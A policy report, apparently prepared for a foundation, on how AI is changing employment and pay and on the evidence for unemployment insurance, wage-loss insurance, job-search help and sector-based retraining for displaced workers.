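Anthropic's workforce shows how work is changing at a firm that uses AI far more than most. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked, and that junior posts made up a smaller share of technical hiring. People's attention had become the bottleneck, and even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. However, an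 AI company is an unusual employer, so its experience may be a poor guide to hospitals or building firms.

The Foundation could usefully fund the data that the American studies lack, which is payroll records for the whole workforce, with age and occupation, linked to how each firm uses AI. Denmark has most of this data. Collecting it in the United States would depend on agencies and employers agreeing to share confidential records, and although a grant could encourage them to agree, it couldn't force them to.

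### Pay and the labor share

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between young workers more and less exposed to AI. Employers seldom cut salaries, so they may adjust by hiring less, and the figures leave out bonuses and shares. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026), who work for the investment firm Apollo, found nearly the opposite for 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025. Real wages grew more slowly where AI use was higher, but they detected no effect on employment. They compared whole occupations by year, which would make a change confined to the youngest workers harder to detect.

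Individual pay can also hold steady while workers as a group receive a smaller share of what the economy produces. The International Business Times reported in December 2026 that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of that year. That put 2026 on course to be the first year below 50% since records began in 1929. One percentage point of that income is more than $300 billion a year, over a thousand times the pledge.

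The labor share falls whenever output per worker grows faster than pay per worker. If output rises by 2% and pay by 1%, a labor share of 50% drops to 49.5%, even though workers are better off. AI could cause such a gap, but so could stronger market power or weaker unions. The share had also fallen for long stretches before generative AI existed.

Labor's share of gross income is also easy to misread because gross income doesn't subtract depreciation, the value equipment loses as it ages. AI chips lose value quickly, so heavy spending on them can lower labor's share without making owners any richer. A tax rule tied to this share, of the kind the Foundation wants to study, could therefore treat a data-center boom as a windfall. Measuring the share after depreciation would reduce that risk.

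### Planning for several futures

Forecasters have done badly with this kind of question. Anthropic cites a well-known estimate that offshoring threatened about a quarter of American jobs. Ten years later, most of those jobs had seen healthy employment growth. The government's projections for each occupation usually get the direction right but are little better than extending past trends. Experts also disagree widely about AI, and Humlum and Vestergaard contrast two of their predictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in 2025 that unemployment could reach 10–20% within one to five years, while the economist Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points to annual productivity growth over a decade.

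Scenario planning is a way to prepare for AI's effects on work despite wide disagreement about them. The planner picks the few factors that matter most and are least certain, such as how fast AI improves and how quickly firms adopt it. Each combination of outcomes becomes a scenario, and the planner works out what it would mean for jobs, pay and taxes. A policy that does tolerably well in every scenario is safer than one that is ideal in only one. The planner also chooses early signs to watch for, so that a government can tell which scenario is developing.

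Anthropic published an example in September 2026, with an interactive model that lets people test their own assumptions, according to Horsley's NPR report, *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026). *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) gives the results for January 2030. The figures start at about $31 trillion in January 2026, roughly the annual output of the US economy. If these figures measure output, readers can combine them with labor's current share of output to calculate how far that share could fall before workers' total pay dropped below what it would be without AI.

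| Scenario | January 2030 | Compared with no AI | Labor share that leaves total pay unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $33.56 trillion | | 49.6% |
| Modest | $34.10 trillion | +1.6% | 48.8% |
| Substantial | $36.34 trillion | +8.3% | 45.8% |
| Extreme | $44.44 trillion | +32.4% | 37.5% |

In the extreme case, workers' share of national income could fall by 12 percentage points without reducing their total earnings, while in the modest case a fall of just one point would leave them worse off. A dramatic AI boom would therefore not necessarily be the worst outcome for total pay, but a few highly paid specialists could receive most of any increase.

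Scenarios mislead when people treat the middle one as a forecast, because nothing in the arithmetic makes "substantial" more likely than "extreme". They also leave out any future the planner didn't think of.

### Simulating households and firms

The simulations that interest the Foundation build on agent-based models, in which each simulated household or firm makes its own decisions. Economists have used such models for decades, usually with fixed rules such as "spend 80% of any extra income". A newer approach uses a language model to generate these decisions from a description of the household or firm.

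In a simulation of AI and jobs, researchers might create thousands of households whose ages, incomes, savings and occupations match official statistics, along with firms that employ them. Each simulated month, firms decide how much to produce, whom to hire and which tasks to give to AI, while households decide how much to spend and whether to look for other work. The program then settles the accounts so that every wage is a cost to some employer and every purchase is income to some seller. Unemployed households spend less, so firms sell less, and these changes carry over into the next month. The researchers run the model many times with a policy and many times without it and compare the results.

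This can capture effects that an exposure score leaves out, such as layoffs in one industry reducing sales in another, but researchers can also make many more errors.

A project at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore shows how to test part of such a model. OpenAI, the company rather than the Foundation, is funding it as one of 14 research projects. *NTU team's AI tool among 14 projects worldwide funded by OpenAI* (Koh, 2026) describes a tool that predicts how households would respond to policies such as cash handouts. Hyeokkoo Eric Kwon's team uses records from about 1.5 million South Koreans who use a mobile budgeting app. The records cover 2023 to 2025 and show how much people earned, how much they spent and where they shopped.

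The app gathers this information from the messages that banks send after each transaction. It removes names and account numbers and groups amounts and times into broad ranges. Kwon wants each profile to fit at least three, five or ten people, depending on how sensitive the data are, so that nobody can trace it to one person. AI agents then simulate households with these profiles. The system should estimate, for example, how much extra spending a $100 voucher for every citizen would cause and on what.

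The team plans to compare the agents' predictions with what the app's users did when South Korea's government handed out money in two rounds, in July and September 2025. People had to spend the money at eligible shops by November.

A fair test must keep those months out of the data used to build the agents. It must also account for the language model's training data, because a model trained on news reports about the 2025 handouts may reproduce the reported result instead of predicting it. The agents should also predict more accurately than a simple rule of thumb. If spending rose by 4%, a simulation that predicted 5% would be no improvement on a rule that predicted 4.5%.

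Even the real records don't directly show what the handouts achieved. Suppose a family spends a $100 voucher on groceries, $70 of which it would have bought anyway, and saves the $70 of its own money that it would have used. The app shows $100 of spending, but the voucher added only $30. To measure that effect, the researchers need to estimate what the family would have spent without the voucher, a problem shared with the studies of employment. People who install a budgeting app may also be more careful with money than their neighbors.

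Koh reports that the tool forecasts far more accurately than traditional simulations, but says the check against the 2025 handouts is still to come. Kwon argues that language models capture complicated behavior that people do not reveal in surveys, but the models can also produce households that are too reasonable and too alike, which would make an economy look calmer than it is.

Even if the tool can predict how households spend handouts, it would still be far from forecasting AI's effect on work. A voucher is a small, temporary gain, and the Korean records contain no episode in which AI put large numbers of people out of a job. The tool, as Koh describes it, also does not include firms that hire and dismiss people, so it could estimate how households spend a new benefit but not how many would need one. The team has $100,000, half of it in credits for OpenAI's models, and hopes to make the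 tool work for any population by February 2027. To do that, the team would need comparable spending data from other countries and a second policy elsewhere to test the tool on.

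## Replacing lost income

Siddarth and Zaremba name easier access to unemployment insurance and "expanded wage loss insurance" as ways to replace some of a displaced worker's lost income. The National Employment Law Project, a workers' advocacy group, explains in *Is Wage Insurance a Worthwhile Option for Displaced Workers?* that unemployment insurance pays part of the old wage until the worker finds a job. Wage-loss insurance starts once the worker takes a new job that pays less than the old one. The United States has had unemployment insurance since the 1930s but has tried wage-loss insurance only on a small scale.

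### How unemployment insurance works

States run unemployment insurance and pay for regular benefits with a payroll tax on employers. To qualify, people must have earned enough over roughly the past year, have lost their job through no fault of their own, and be looking for another. They usually have to confirm every week that they are still looking.

Most states pay about half of a worker's former wage, up to a maximum:

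weekly benefit = the smaller of (½ × old weekly pay) and (state maximum)

States set the maximum weekly unemployment benefit and the number of weeks it lasts. Florida pays at most $275 a week, for as few as 12 weeks when unemployment is low. Many other states pay for up to 26 weeks, and some have maximums above $1,000. A 2025 Senate bill would have required every state to offer 26 weeks, replace 75% of wages and set its maximum to at least two-thirds of the state's average wage, according to the Office of Senator Bennet's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025). The table shows the most that two workers could collect under each set of rules.

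| Rules | Worker paid $800 a week | Worker paid $2,000 a week |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, 12 weeks | $275 a week, $3,300 in all | $275 a week, $3,300 in all |
| State with a $1,000 maximum, 26 weeks | $400 a week, $10,400 in all | $1,000 a week, $26,000 in all |
| 2025 bill, in a state with an average wage of $1,200 | $600 a week, $15,600 in all | $800 a week, $20,800 in all |

The maximum benefit matters more for job losses from AI than it did for factory closures, because many of the most exposed occupations pay well. A programmer earning $2,000 a week would get 14% of that in Florida.

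When unemployment is high, a federal program can add 13 or 20 weeks of benefits after regular benefits run out, depending on state law and conditions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance*. But the basic extension can last at most half as long as the regular benefit, so a Floridian with 12 weeks of regular benefits would get six more.

In October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, released a draft that builds on the 2025 bill. Benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5% (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). That trigger suits a deep recession better than the collapse of one occupation. If a third of the country's roughly 2.8 million customer service representatives lost their jobs and none found another, the national unemployment rate would rise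 by only about half a percentage point.

### Who goes without it

In an ordinary year before the pandemic, only about three in ten unemployed Americans received unemployment insurance. Many of the others didn't qualify. Employers pay no payroll tax for independent contractors, so freelancers and gig workers usually have no coverage. The country had an estimated 16.5 million self-employed people in 2025, according to Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance*. People looking for a first job don't qualify because they have no earnings record, and part-time workers may have earned too little. More generous benefits would therefore do little for young people who can't find a first job because firms are hiring fewer beginners.

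Other people qualify for unemployment benefits but never apply. A 2018 Bureau of Labor Statistics survey found that about three-quarters of unemployed people who had worked recently had not applied. Three in five of these non-applicants thought they were ineligible, and some were surely wrong. Others expect to find work soon, give up on the forms or dislike the idea of claiming.

Employers have a reason to contest claims because a firm's tax rate rises when its former workers collect benefits. Marta Lachowska, Isaac Sorkin and Stephen Woodbury found in records from Washington State that workers were less likely to claim after leaving firms that tended to appeal, and that low-paid workers claimed less often than middle-wage workers. The tax is also a weak deterrent to mass layoffs because states cap the increases, a problem raised in AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job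 Loss*. Once a firm pays the top rate, other employers bear much of the cost of its further layoffs.

During the pandemic, Congress temporarily extended unemployment benefits to the self-employed and gig workers, and the share of unemployed people receiving benefits reached 88%, according to Equitable Growth. The share was 90% in California but 25% in Florida, where more than a fifth of claimants used up their benefits in 2020, compared with 6% nationally. Federal money alone evidently could not make up for differences between state programs.

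Wyden's draft would create a permanent "jobseeker's allowance" for people outside the regular unemployment system, including gig workers, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). Hertel-Fernandez (2026) goes further in *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, proposing that labor unions run jobless benefits, which might help people claim them and increase union membership.

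Helping eligible people claim benefits may be the cheapest way for the Foundation to replace lost income, because the state pays the benefits. If the Foundation spent $100 per person on advice, and one person in twenty received benefits as a result, each successful claim would cost it $2,000 and bring the worker $6,750 ($450 a week for 15 weeks). A randomized trial could establish whether one in twenty is realistic.

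### Longer benefits and job search

Solon and Gramm, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, object that past safety nets did little for people changing jobs and that new ones could leave millions of workers idle. Economists have studied the narrower question of whether people take longer to find work when benefits last longer.

Longer benefits do extend the time people spend out of work, though usually by much less than the extension itself. Andrew Johnston and Alexandre Mas studied Missouri, which abruptly cut the maximum duration of benefits by 16 weeks in April 2011. They compared people who claimed just before and just after the change, and estimated that each month of benefits removed shortened the average time without work by about a quarter of a month. Johannes Schmieder, Till von Wachter and Stefan Bender used age limits in Germany's rules and found an effect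 of roughly a tenth of a month per month of benefits. If those rates held for an extension from 26 to 52 weeks, the average recipient would spend 2.5 to 6.5 more weeks out of work.

Some of the extra time that people on benefits spend out of work is useful. Raj Chetty estimated in 2008 that about 60% of the effect of benefits on time out of work came from people having cash to live on, and the rest from a weaker incentive to take a job. Without benefits, someone with no savings may take the first job available, even if it's a poor match. In a 2025 Federal Reserve survey that Equitable Growth cites, 37% of people could not have covered a $400 purchase with cash or its equivalent.

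Johnston and Mas found that Missouri's labor market absorbed the extra job seekers without crowding out others, but the extra job seekers came from many kinds of work. Ten thousand bookkeepers looking for bookkeeping jobs while the occupation shrank would have a harder time, and cutting their benefits would do less to get them hired.

### Paying part of a wage gap

Displaced workers can end up much poorer even if they find new jobs quickly. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that long-serving Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs in the 1980s were still earning about 25% less than expected some six years later. For such workers, lower pay in the next job usually accounts for most of the loss, according to a research summary in IZA World of Labor. Unemployment insurance does not make up for that lower pay. *The Case for Wage Insurance* (LaLonde 2007) therefore recommends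 rethinking help for long-serving workers.

Economists have proposed wage-loss insurance since at least the late 1980s, as Hyman, Kovak and colleagues (2021), in *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories*, recount. Congress tried it in the 2000s within Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program for people who lost jobs because of international trade. Workers qualified for the wage payments if they were at least 50 when they started the new job and the job paid no more than $50,000 a year. It generally had to be full-time, though part-time work could count alongside approved training. The government paid

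annual payment = ½ × (old annual wage − new annual wage)

for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000 in total under the program's most recent rules.

| Old wage | New wage | Half the gap, per year | Total payment | Share of two-year loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $48,000 | $40,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 | 50% |
| $62,000 | $38,000 | $12,000 | $10,000 | 21% |
| $120,000 | $70,000 | $25,000 | $0 | 0% |

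The worker whose pay falls from $62,000 to $38,000 reaches the limit after ten months. The worker whose pay falls from $120,000 to $70,000, perhaps a programmer, loses the most money but gets nothing because the new job pays too much to qualify. A version for AI would need higher limits, or it would exclude many of the best-paid workers whose jobs are exposed to AI.

The whole pledge would fund 25,000 full payments of $10,000, before running costs. That is enough for about 3% of the roughly 870,000 long-serving workers who lose jobs in a typical year.

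The Labor Department's authority to approve new groups of workers for Trade Adjustment Assistance, which includes wage insurance, lapsed in July 2022. "Expanded" wage-loss insurance in the United States would therefore largely mean restarting that coverage.

### Workers on either side of 50

Hyman, Kovak and Leive, in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, used the age rule to measure what the payments achieved. They compared people who lost their jobs shortly before turning 50 with people who lost them shortly after, a method called regression discontinuity. The two groups should be nearly identical except that only the older one could get the payments. Comparing recipients with everyone else would make the program look harmful, because people receive wage-loss insurance only if they have taken a pay cut.

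*Wage Insurance* (2024), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's blog Liberty Street Economics, summarizes a study that linked government records for 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms between 2007 and 2014. Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years, but the effect had faded to zero after four. Eligible workers also earned over $18,000, or 26%, more across the four years, not counting the insurance payments.

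Those figures imply that similar workers without the insurance earned about $69,000 over four years, or about $17,000 a year, counting people with no job as earning nothing. Most of the gain came from returning to work sooner. Eligible workers did not end up at worse firms or have slower wage growth, which makes it less likely that the payments pushed them into bad jobs.

Hyman and colleagues also estimate that, even under conservative assumptions, the program paid for itself by raising tax revenue and reducing spending on unemployment benefits.

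This is strong evidence about these workers, but I would expect a smaller saving elsewhere. Workers under 50 could receive extended unemployment payments tied to mandatory training, while those over 50 could choose wage-loss insurance, which required no training. Part of the effect may therefore come from avoiding long and costly unemployment payments. Someone displaced by AI who has only 12 or 26 weeks of ordinary benefits gives up less by taking a job early, and the government saves less. The method also measures the effect at about age 50, so it doesn't show how a 30-year-old would respond.

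### Older trials

A Canadian trial from the 1990s is the closest comparison, and its results were much weaker. The Earnings Supplement Project randomly selected displaced workers in five cities and offered them 75% of their lost earnings for up to two years if they took a full-time job within 26 weeks. The offer raised full-time employment by only a few percentage points and barely reduced spending on unemployment benefits. The Canadian offer was more generous than the American formula, so generosity alone can't explain the difference. The Canadian comparison group had ordinary unemployment benefits, which fits the suspicion that the American result depends partly on what the payments replaced.

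Another Canadian trial, the Self-Sufficiency Project, had much larger effects on a different group. Single parents who had spent at least a year on welfare could receive a supplement for up to three years if they left welfare for full-time work. About 29% of those offered the supplement worked full time, compared with 14% of the control group, but the difference disappeared after the payments ended. These parents had far more to gain from the supplement than most displaced workers would.

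One-off bonuses can also help people return to work sooner. In 1984 Illinois offered randomly chosen claimants $500 if they found a job within 11 weeks and kept it for four months. The offer shortened their time on benefits by just over a week on average, and later trials in Washington and Pennsylvania found smaller effects.

Paying people to accept lower-paid work probably gets some of them back to work sooner, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. IZA World of Labor recommends more demonstration projects because the evidence is limited but suggests that critics may have overstated the many potential problems they list.

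### Proving that AI took the job

A benefit reserved for people who lose their jobs to AI needs a way to identify them. Trade Adjustment Assistance had to identify people who lost their jobs because of trade. Workers, a union or an employer filed a petition, and investigators decided whether trade had contributed importantly to the layoffs. The investigators could look at import figures and ask a firm's customers whether they had switched to foreign suppliers.

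AI leaves no record comparable to the import figures that help link job losses to trade. A manager who cuts a team may be responding to AI, weak sales and an earlier hiring spree at once. A translation agency that never used AI may close because its customers use it. When a graduate never gets hired, no employer can certify the cause.

Suppose that 1,000 people in an occupation lose their jobs in a normal year, and AI raises the number to 1,300. AI caused 300 of the losses, or 23%, but nobody can tell which 300. If each worker must show that AI was the most likely cause, hardly anyone will qualify. If everyone in the occupation who loses a job qualifies, 1,000 of the 1,300 payments will go to people who would have lost their jobs anyway. The figure of 300 also assumes that economists can separate the effect of AI from the effects of interest rates and other factors, which they have struggled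 to do even with millions of payroll records.

Employers can't be relied on to report whether AI caused a layoff. Since March 2025, New York has asked firms filing mass-layoff notices whether AI or automation contributed, and in the early months almost none said yes. A firm might blame AI to impress investors, or deny its role to avoid criticism. If benefits or taxes depended on the answer, people would have even more reason to distort it.

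GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counted six bills from March 2025 to March 2026 that explicitly targeted AI's effects on labor. The bills mainly covered data and training. Some require attributing layoffs to AI, but GovAI questions whether anyone can do so reliably.

Senator Mark Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026*, proposed in July, would not require workers to show that AI was the "sole or primary cause" of a job loss. The Labor Department would instead set priorities using unemployment claims, wage records, hiring trends and exposure to AI. Priority groups include recent graduates and entry-level workers facing weaker hiring. The fund could pay for pilots of wage insurance and unemployment benefits, among other things.

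Wyden's draft takes both approaches. Its changes to regular unemployment insurance would apply whatever caused the job loss, while a new program called Transition Wages would give people displaced by AI up to 26 extra weeks of support while they retrain, according to Blake. Someone would have to decide which workers had been displaced by AI. Blake thinks the draft is unlikely to pass because Democrats lack a Senate majority. Bramwell (2026) reports in *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly’s Labor-Focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* that Senator Mark Kelly's September bill would tax large technology companies to fund worker programs and higher unemployment benefits.

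It seems better to provide income support regardless of why someone lost their job. Brainard, Litan and Warren, in *Insuring America's Workers in a New Era of Offshoring*, proposed wage insurance for permanently displaced workers in general, and the Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* favors protecting people who lose a job "for any reason". In the example above, this would mean paying more than four times as many people as AI displaced. But the other 1,000 need income too, and nobody would have to wait for an investigation.

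### When a whole occupation shrinks

Wage-loss insurance assumes that a worker can find another job and that the worst of the loss is temporary. Both assumptions could fail if AI removes most of an occupation. A worker who earned $60,000 a year and then earns 25% less for ten years loses $150,000, and a full payment would replace 7% of that. People leaving the same occupation would also compete for the same jobs, which could lower wages in those jobs.

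If workers just over 50 took jobs that workers just under 50 would otherwise have found, the comparison between them overstates how many jobs the insurance added. The problem was probably small for a program spread over 1,000 firms, but it would be larger if thousands of people in one city received payments at once.

Employers might also keep part of the money by offering lower wages. Without the payment limit, the worker who used to earn $62,000 would get an $11,000 supplement in a $40,000 job, for a total of $51,000. If the employer offered $36,000 instead, the supplement would rise to $13,000 and the worker would have $49,000. The employer would save $4,000, while the worker would lose $2,000 and the program would pay $2,000 more. Liberty Street Economics warns that a larger program could lower wage offers in this way. In a small program, few employers know or care which applicants qualify.

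The $50,000 wage limit creates another odd incentive. This worker would receive $10,000 in supplements over two years in a job paying $49,000 but none in a job paying $51,000, so the lower-paid job would be worth $6,000 more over that period. Reducing the payment gradually as the new wage rises would avoid this but would require a more complicated formula.

### What a foundation can test

A national program that paid an average of $6,000 to a third of the 870,000 workers displaced each year would cost about $1.7 billion a year, far more than the $250 million pledge. The government might recover that cost through higher tax revenue and lower benefit payments, but the Foundation would not.

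Selling the insurance privately would also be difficult. Workers who expect to lose their jobs would be the most eager to buy it, which would drive up the price and put off everyone else. Nathaniel Hendren found in 2017 that what people know about their own risk of job loss is enough to explain why companies don't sell unemployment insurance. A government can avoid this problem by making everyone contribute.

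A trial is affordable, however. Detecting an improvement of four percentage points takes around 2,500 people in each group, by the usual rule of thumb for sample sizes. If a fifth of those offered insurance received the full $10,000, the payments would total $5 million. Including workers under 50 and people with only ordinary unemployment benefits would address the largest gaps in the American evidence.

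To find out whether employers lower their wage offers, the researchers would have to offer the insurance to every displaced worker in some randomly chosen areas and to none in others. If the chosen areas had 20,000 displaced workers and a fifth of them received $8,000 each, the payments would total $32 million, or about an eighth of the pledge. Few other private funders could afford that experiment, and no government is likely to adopt the insurance nationally based on one program for older workers hurt by trade.

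## Helping people into new jobs

Income support gives displaced workers time to look for a job. Someone who has spent twenty years in a shrinking occupation may also need advice on where else to look, or a skill that other employers want. Programs that provide these range from a few hours with an adviser to two years at college. Siddarth and Zaremba write that traditional retraining has "mixed evidence". That fairly describes the average, but a few programs have raised people's earnings for most of a decade.

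### Help with the search

The cheapest option is an adviser who reviews a person's résumé, suggests openings and checks on progress. The research firm Mathematica tested this for the US Labor Department at more than 200 job centers, with over 34,000 people who enrolled between November 2011 and April 2013. It used a lottery to give each person access to basic services only, basic services plus intensive help from staff, or both plus federal training money under the Workforce Investment Act.

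Access to intensive help raised earnings by $3,300 to $7,100 over 30 months, or 7–20%, depending on the data source. The programs spent about $1.8 billion on 7 million people, or roughly $260 each, but that average includes both people who needed very little and people who took expensive courses. Mathematica concluded that the intensive help was worth its cost for both taxpayers and job seekers.

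Offering job seekers money for training produced no clear gain, but the trial was a weak test of training. Only a minority of job seekers could get the money, and many people without the offer paid for courses from other sources.

effect of the offer = (extra share of people who train) × (effect of training on each)

If the offer raises the share who train by 10 percentage points, and training adds $3,000 a year to a person's pay, average earnings rise by only $300 a year. Chance differences between the groups could easily hide that.

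Some job-search programs work partly through pressure. Dan Black, Jeffrey Smith and colleagues studied a 1990s program in Kentucky that required people on unemployment benefits to attend job-search services. It shortened claims by about two weeks and raised earnings by more than $1,000, but many people stopped claiming as soon as they learned they had to attend. A voluntary program funded by a foundation would not create that pressure.

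Advice can also help one person at another's expense. In France, Bruno Crépon and colleagues varied by area the share of young job seekers who received intensive help. After eight months, those who got it were more likely to have a stable job, but the advantage soon faded and arose partly because job seekers who had not received help lost out. Katz, Roth and colleagues point out in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2021) that others lost out mainly where unemployment was high. In a city where AI had cut thousands of similar jobs, advice could therefore look more effective than it is, as could wage-loss insurance.

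### Moving experience to another occupation

Siddarth and Zaremba also want to help people find new roles that use their experience. An adviser or a website can compare the tasks in someone's old job with those in other occupations, or look at which jobs people with the same work history took next, and then show the person vacancies in the occupations that fit.

Michèle Belot, Philipp Kircher and Paul Muller tried this in Edinburgh with a job-search website that suggested related occupations to half its users. Those users considered a wider range of jobs and got more interviews, especially if they had been searching narrowly.

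Steffen Altmann and colleagues ran a much larger version in Denmark. Working hours and earnings rose by about 9% over the following year where fewer than half of job seekers saw the suggestions. The gains were smaller where more job seekers saw the suggestions, because the website directed similar people to the same vacancies. Spreading the suggestions across more occupations might reduce that problem. An online service costs almost nothing per extra user, so even a small gain would justify it, but only if the gain remains when everyone uses the service.

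### Short courses

Most federal retraining in the United States now comes under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, which replaced an older law in 2014. People who qualify can receive a voucher for a course. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) reports that about 200,000 people a year get one, at a total cost of $500 million, or $2,500 each. Recipients must choose among more than 75,000 programs without comparable figures on how earlier students fared.

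Jacobs and Canedy examined about 23 million records of people who used the system, mostly between 2017 and 2023. Fewer than one in twenty received any training. Of all participants with adequate records, 45% returned to the same industry and 27% to the same occupation. People who trained were more likely to change industry or occupation. Many had been customer service representatives or cashiers, and afterwards 16% drove heavy trucks and 13% were nurses or medical assistants.

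About three-quarters of trainees earned more after the program than before it. That doesn't by itself show that the program raised their pay, because people tend to enroll just after their earnings have dropped. Someone who usually makes $30,000 might make $15,000 in a bad year, take a course, and then return to $30,000, doubling their pay even if the course taught them nothing.

Randomized trials avoid this mistake because the control group recovers too. Anthropic's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs*, by the independent researcher David Roodman and Anthropic's Maxim Massenkoff, combines 56 such trials from the United States. On average, the offer of a training place raised employment by two to three percentage points and earnings by roughly $1,000 a year, at a cost of about $13,000. The newsletter Work Shift gives the earnings gain as $800. The effect is similar in developing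 countries, where Carranza and McKenzie put the average employment gain from skills training at four percentage points.

### Training for one sector

A few programs have done far better by preparing people for jobs in a single industry. Staff first ask local employers which positions they struggle to fill and what those positions require. They screen applicants for basic skills and motivation, then teach technical material and workplace habits. Trainees take an exam for a certificate that many employers recognize. Staff then introduce them to employers and often stay in touch after they start work.

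Katz and colleagues reviewed four randomized evaluations covering eight such programs and 6,465 people. Earnings rose by 14% to 38% in the year after training, and in the three evaluations with long follow-ups, the latest measured gains were still 12% to 34%. One of the four, WorkAdvance, tested the same model with separate organizations in New York, Ohio and Oklahoma.

The table draws on Katz and colleagues and on two Arnold Ventures summaries, *Evidence Summary for Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* (2025) and *Project QUEST* (2024). Arnold Ventures, a foundation, paid for some of the follow-up research.

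| Program | People in trial | Length | Cost per person | Effect on yearly earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per Scholas (information technology, New York) | 700 | 15 weeks | $8,000 | +14–15% in years 7–8, +5–6% in years 9–10 |
| Project QUEST (health care, San Antonio) | 410 | 23 months | $14,400 | Slightly negative in years 1–2, +15–20% in years 9–14 |
| Year Up (technology and finance, ages 18–24) | over 2,500 | 12 months | $23,135 | +41% in year 3, +34% in year 5 |
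| Other three WorkAdvance sites | about 1,860 | 2–32 weeks | up to $7,500 | No significant effect in year 7 |

The costs are in the prices of different years, and those for Year Up and the three WorkAdvance sites subtract the cost of similar services that the control group received elsewhere. Some of the later estimates are imprecise, so the Per Scholas gains in years 9 and 10 and the QUEST gains in years 13 and 14 could be due to chance.

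People in these programs mostly gained by getting better jobs. Per Scholas raised employment in years 2 and 3. From year 5, the treatment and control groups were equally likely to be working, but the treatment group still earned more. Katz and colleagues found that WorkAdvance more than doubled the share of people working in the targeted industries after two years.

The evidence is less clear on which ingredient matters most. Screening alone cannot explain the gains, because the lottery took place after it and the control group had passed too. Two WorkAdvance sites began by placing people in jobs quickly and later switched to training them first. Katz and colleagues take the pattern of results as suggestive evidence that the training itself is crucial. They also explain why employers might provide less training in widely useful skills than the economy could use. A firm that pays for such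 training may lose the worker to a competitor.

Roodman and Massenkoff say that attempts to replicate sector programs have often failed. Per Scholas was already well established when WorkAdvance began, while the Ohio and Oklahoma sites were building largely new programs. MDRC's *Employment and Earnings Effects of the WorkAdvance Demonstration After Seven Years* reports a significant rise in average earnings only at Per Scholas, although two of the other sites raised the share of people above a higher earnings threshold. Both Per Scholas trials took place in the Bronx, and a trial outside New York is under way. Good relationships with employers can take years to develop, even with a grant.

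### How long a program takes to pay for itself

Per Scholas cost $5,754 per person in 2013 prices, or $8,000 after adjusting for inflation, as shown in the table. Over ten years, people offered the training earned about $42,000 more in total than the control group. Roughly $27,000 of that came in the first six years and $15,000 in years 7 to 10. Trainees gain little in the first year because they spend part of it in class. If the $27,000 came evenly over years 2 to 6, the gain was about $5,400 a year.

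years to pay back = cost per person ÷ yearly gain = $5,754 ÷ $5,400 ≈ 1.1

The program therefore covered its cost early in the third year after enrollment. Discounting later gains by 3% a year lowers the ten-year total to about $36,000, still six times the cost.

But the worker receives most of that money, and someone else pays for the course. If the government collected a quarter of the gain through higher taxes and lower benefits, it would recover $1,350 a year and break even during the sixth year. At the average cost and gain in Roodman and Massenkoff's review, breaking even would take 13 years, which is longer than most researchers follow participants.

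These figures make the high failure rate of copies less discouraging. Suppose a funder backed four new sites, and one did as well as Per Scholas while the other three achieved nothing. The average gain would be $10,500 per person over ten years, more than even the most expensive WorkAdvance site cost per person. The funder could then close the three weak sites and expand the good one. At $8,000 per person, the whole pledge would pay to train about 31,000 people.

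### Long retraining

Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal program that also offered wage-loss insurance, paid for up to three years of training and extended people's unemployment benefits while they studied. Benjamin Hyman, who also worked on the wage-insurance research, studied the training side in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), using 20 years of earnings records. He compared workers whose petitions were decided by lenient investigators with workers whose petitions went to stricter ones. Petitions were assigned to investigators almost at random, so the two groups should otherwise have been alike.

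Workers gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained. After ten years they were about $50,000 ahead in total, though by then they no longer earned more each year. Extended benefits explain some of the program's appeal, but Hyman attributes the lasting gains mainly to training.

Jacobs (2025), in *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining*, describes an earlier national evaluation that found worse results. It matched participants with similar displaced workers outside the program and found that participants were still earning slightly less than those workers four years after losing their jobs. A four-year follow-up captures the full cost of a long course but only part of its benefit. Matching also requires the two groups to be alike in ways that records do not show, such as how bad their prospects were. Hyman's method handles that problem better.

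The subject people study also matters. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan followed displaced workers in Washington State who attended community college. They estimated that a year of technical, mathematical or science courses raised earnings by about 14% for men and 29% for women, while less technical courses raised them little or not at all.

### Workers whose jobs are exposed to AI

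The most direct research on retraining and AI, *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025), uses the same federal records as Jacobs and Canedy. It compared people who took training with similar people who received only job-search help. Trainees from the more exposed half of occupations gained about $1,470 a quarter, around 25% less than other trainees. Those who aimed for another AI-intensive occupation gained about $1,040, or 29% less than exposed workers who chose more general training.

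In a revised, more optimistic version with data to 2024, Hyman and colleagues estimate that returns for people from highly exposed occupations rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. They attribute the increase mainly to people moving into less exposed work, and to a lesser extent to courses that teach skills useful alongside AI.

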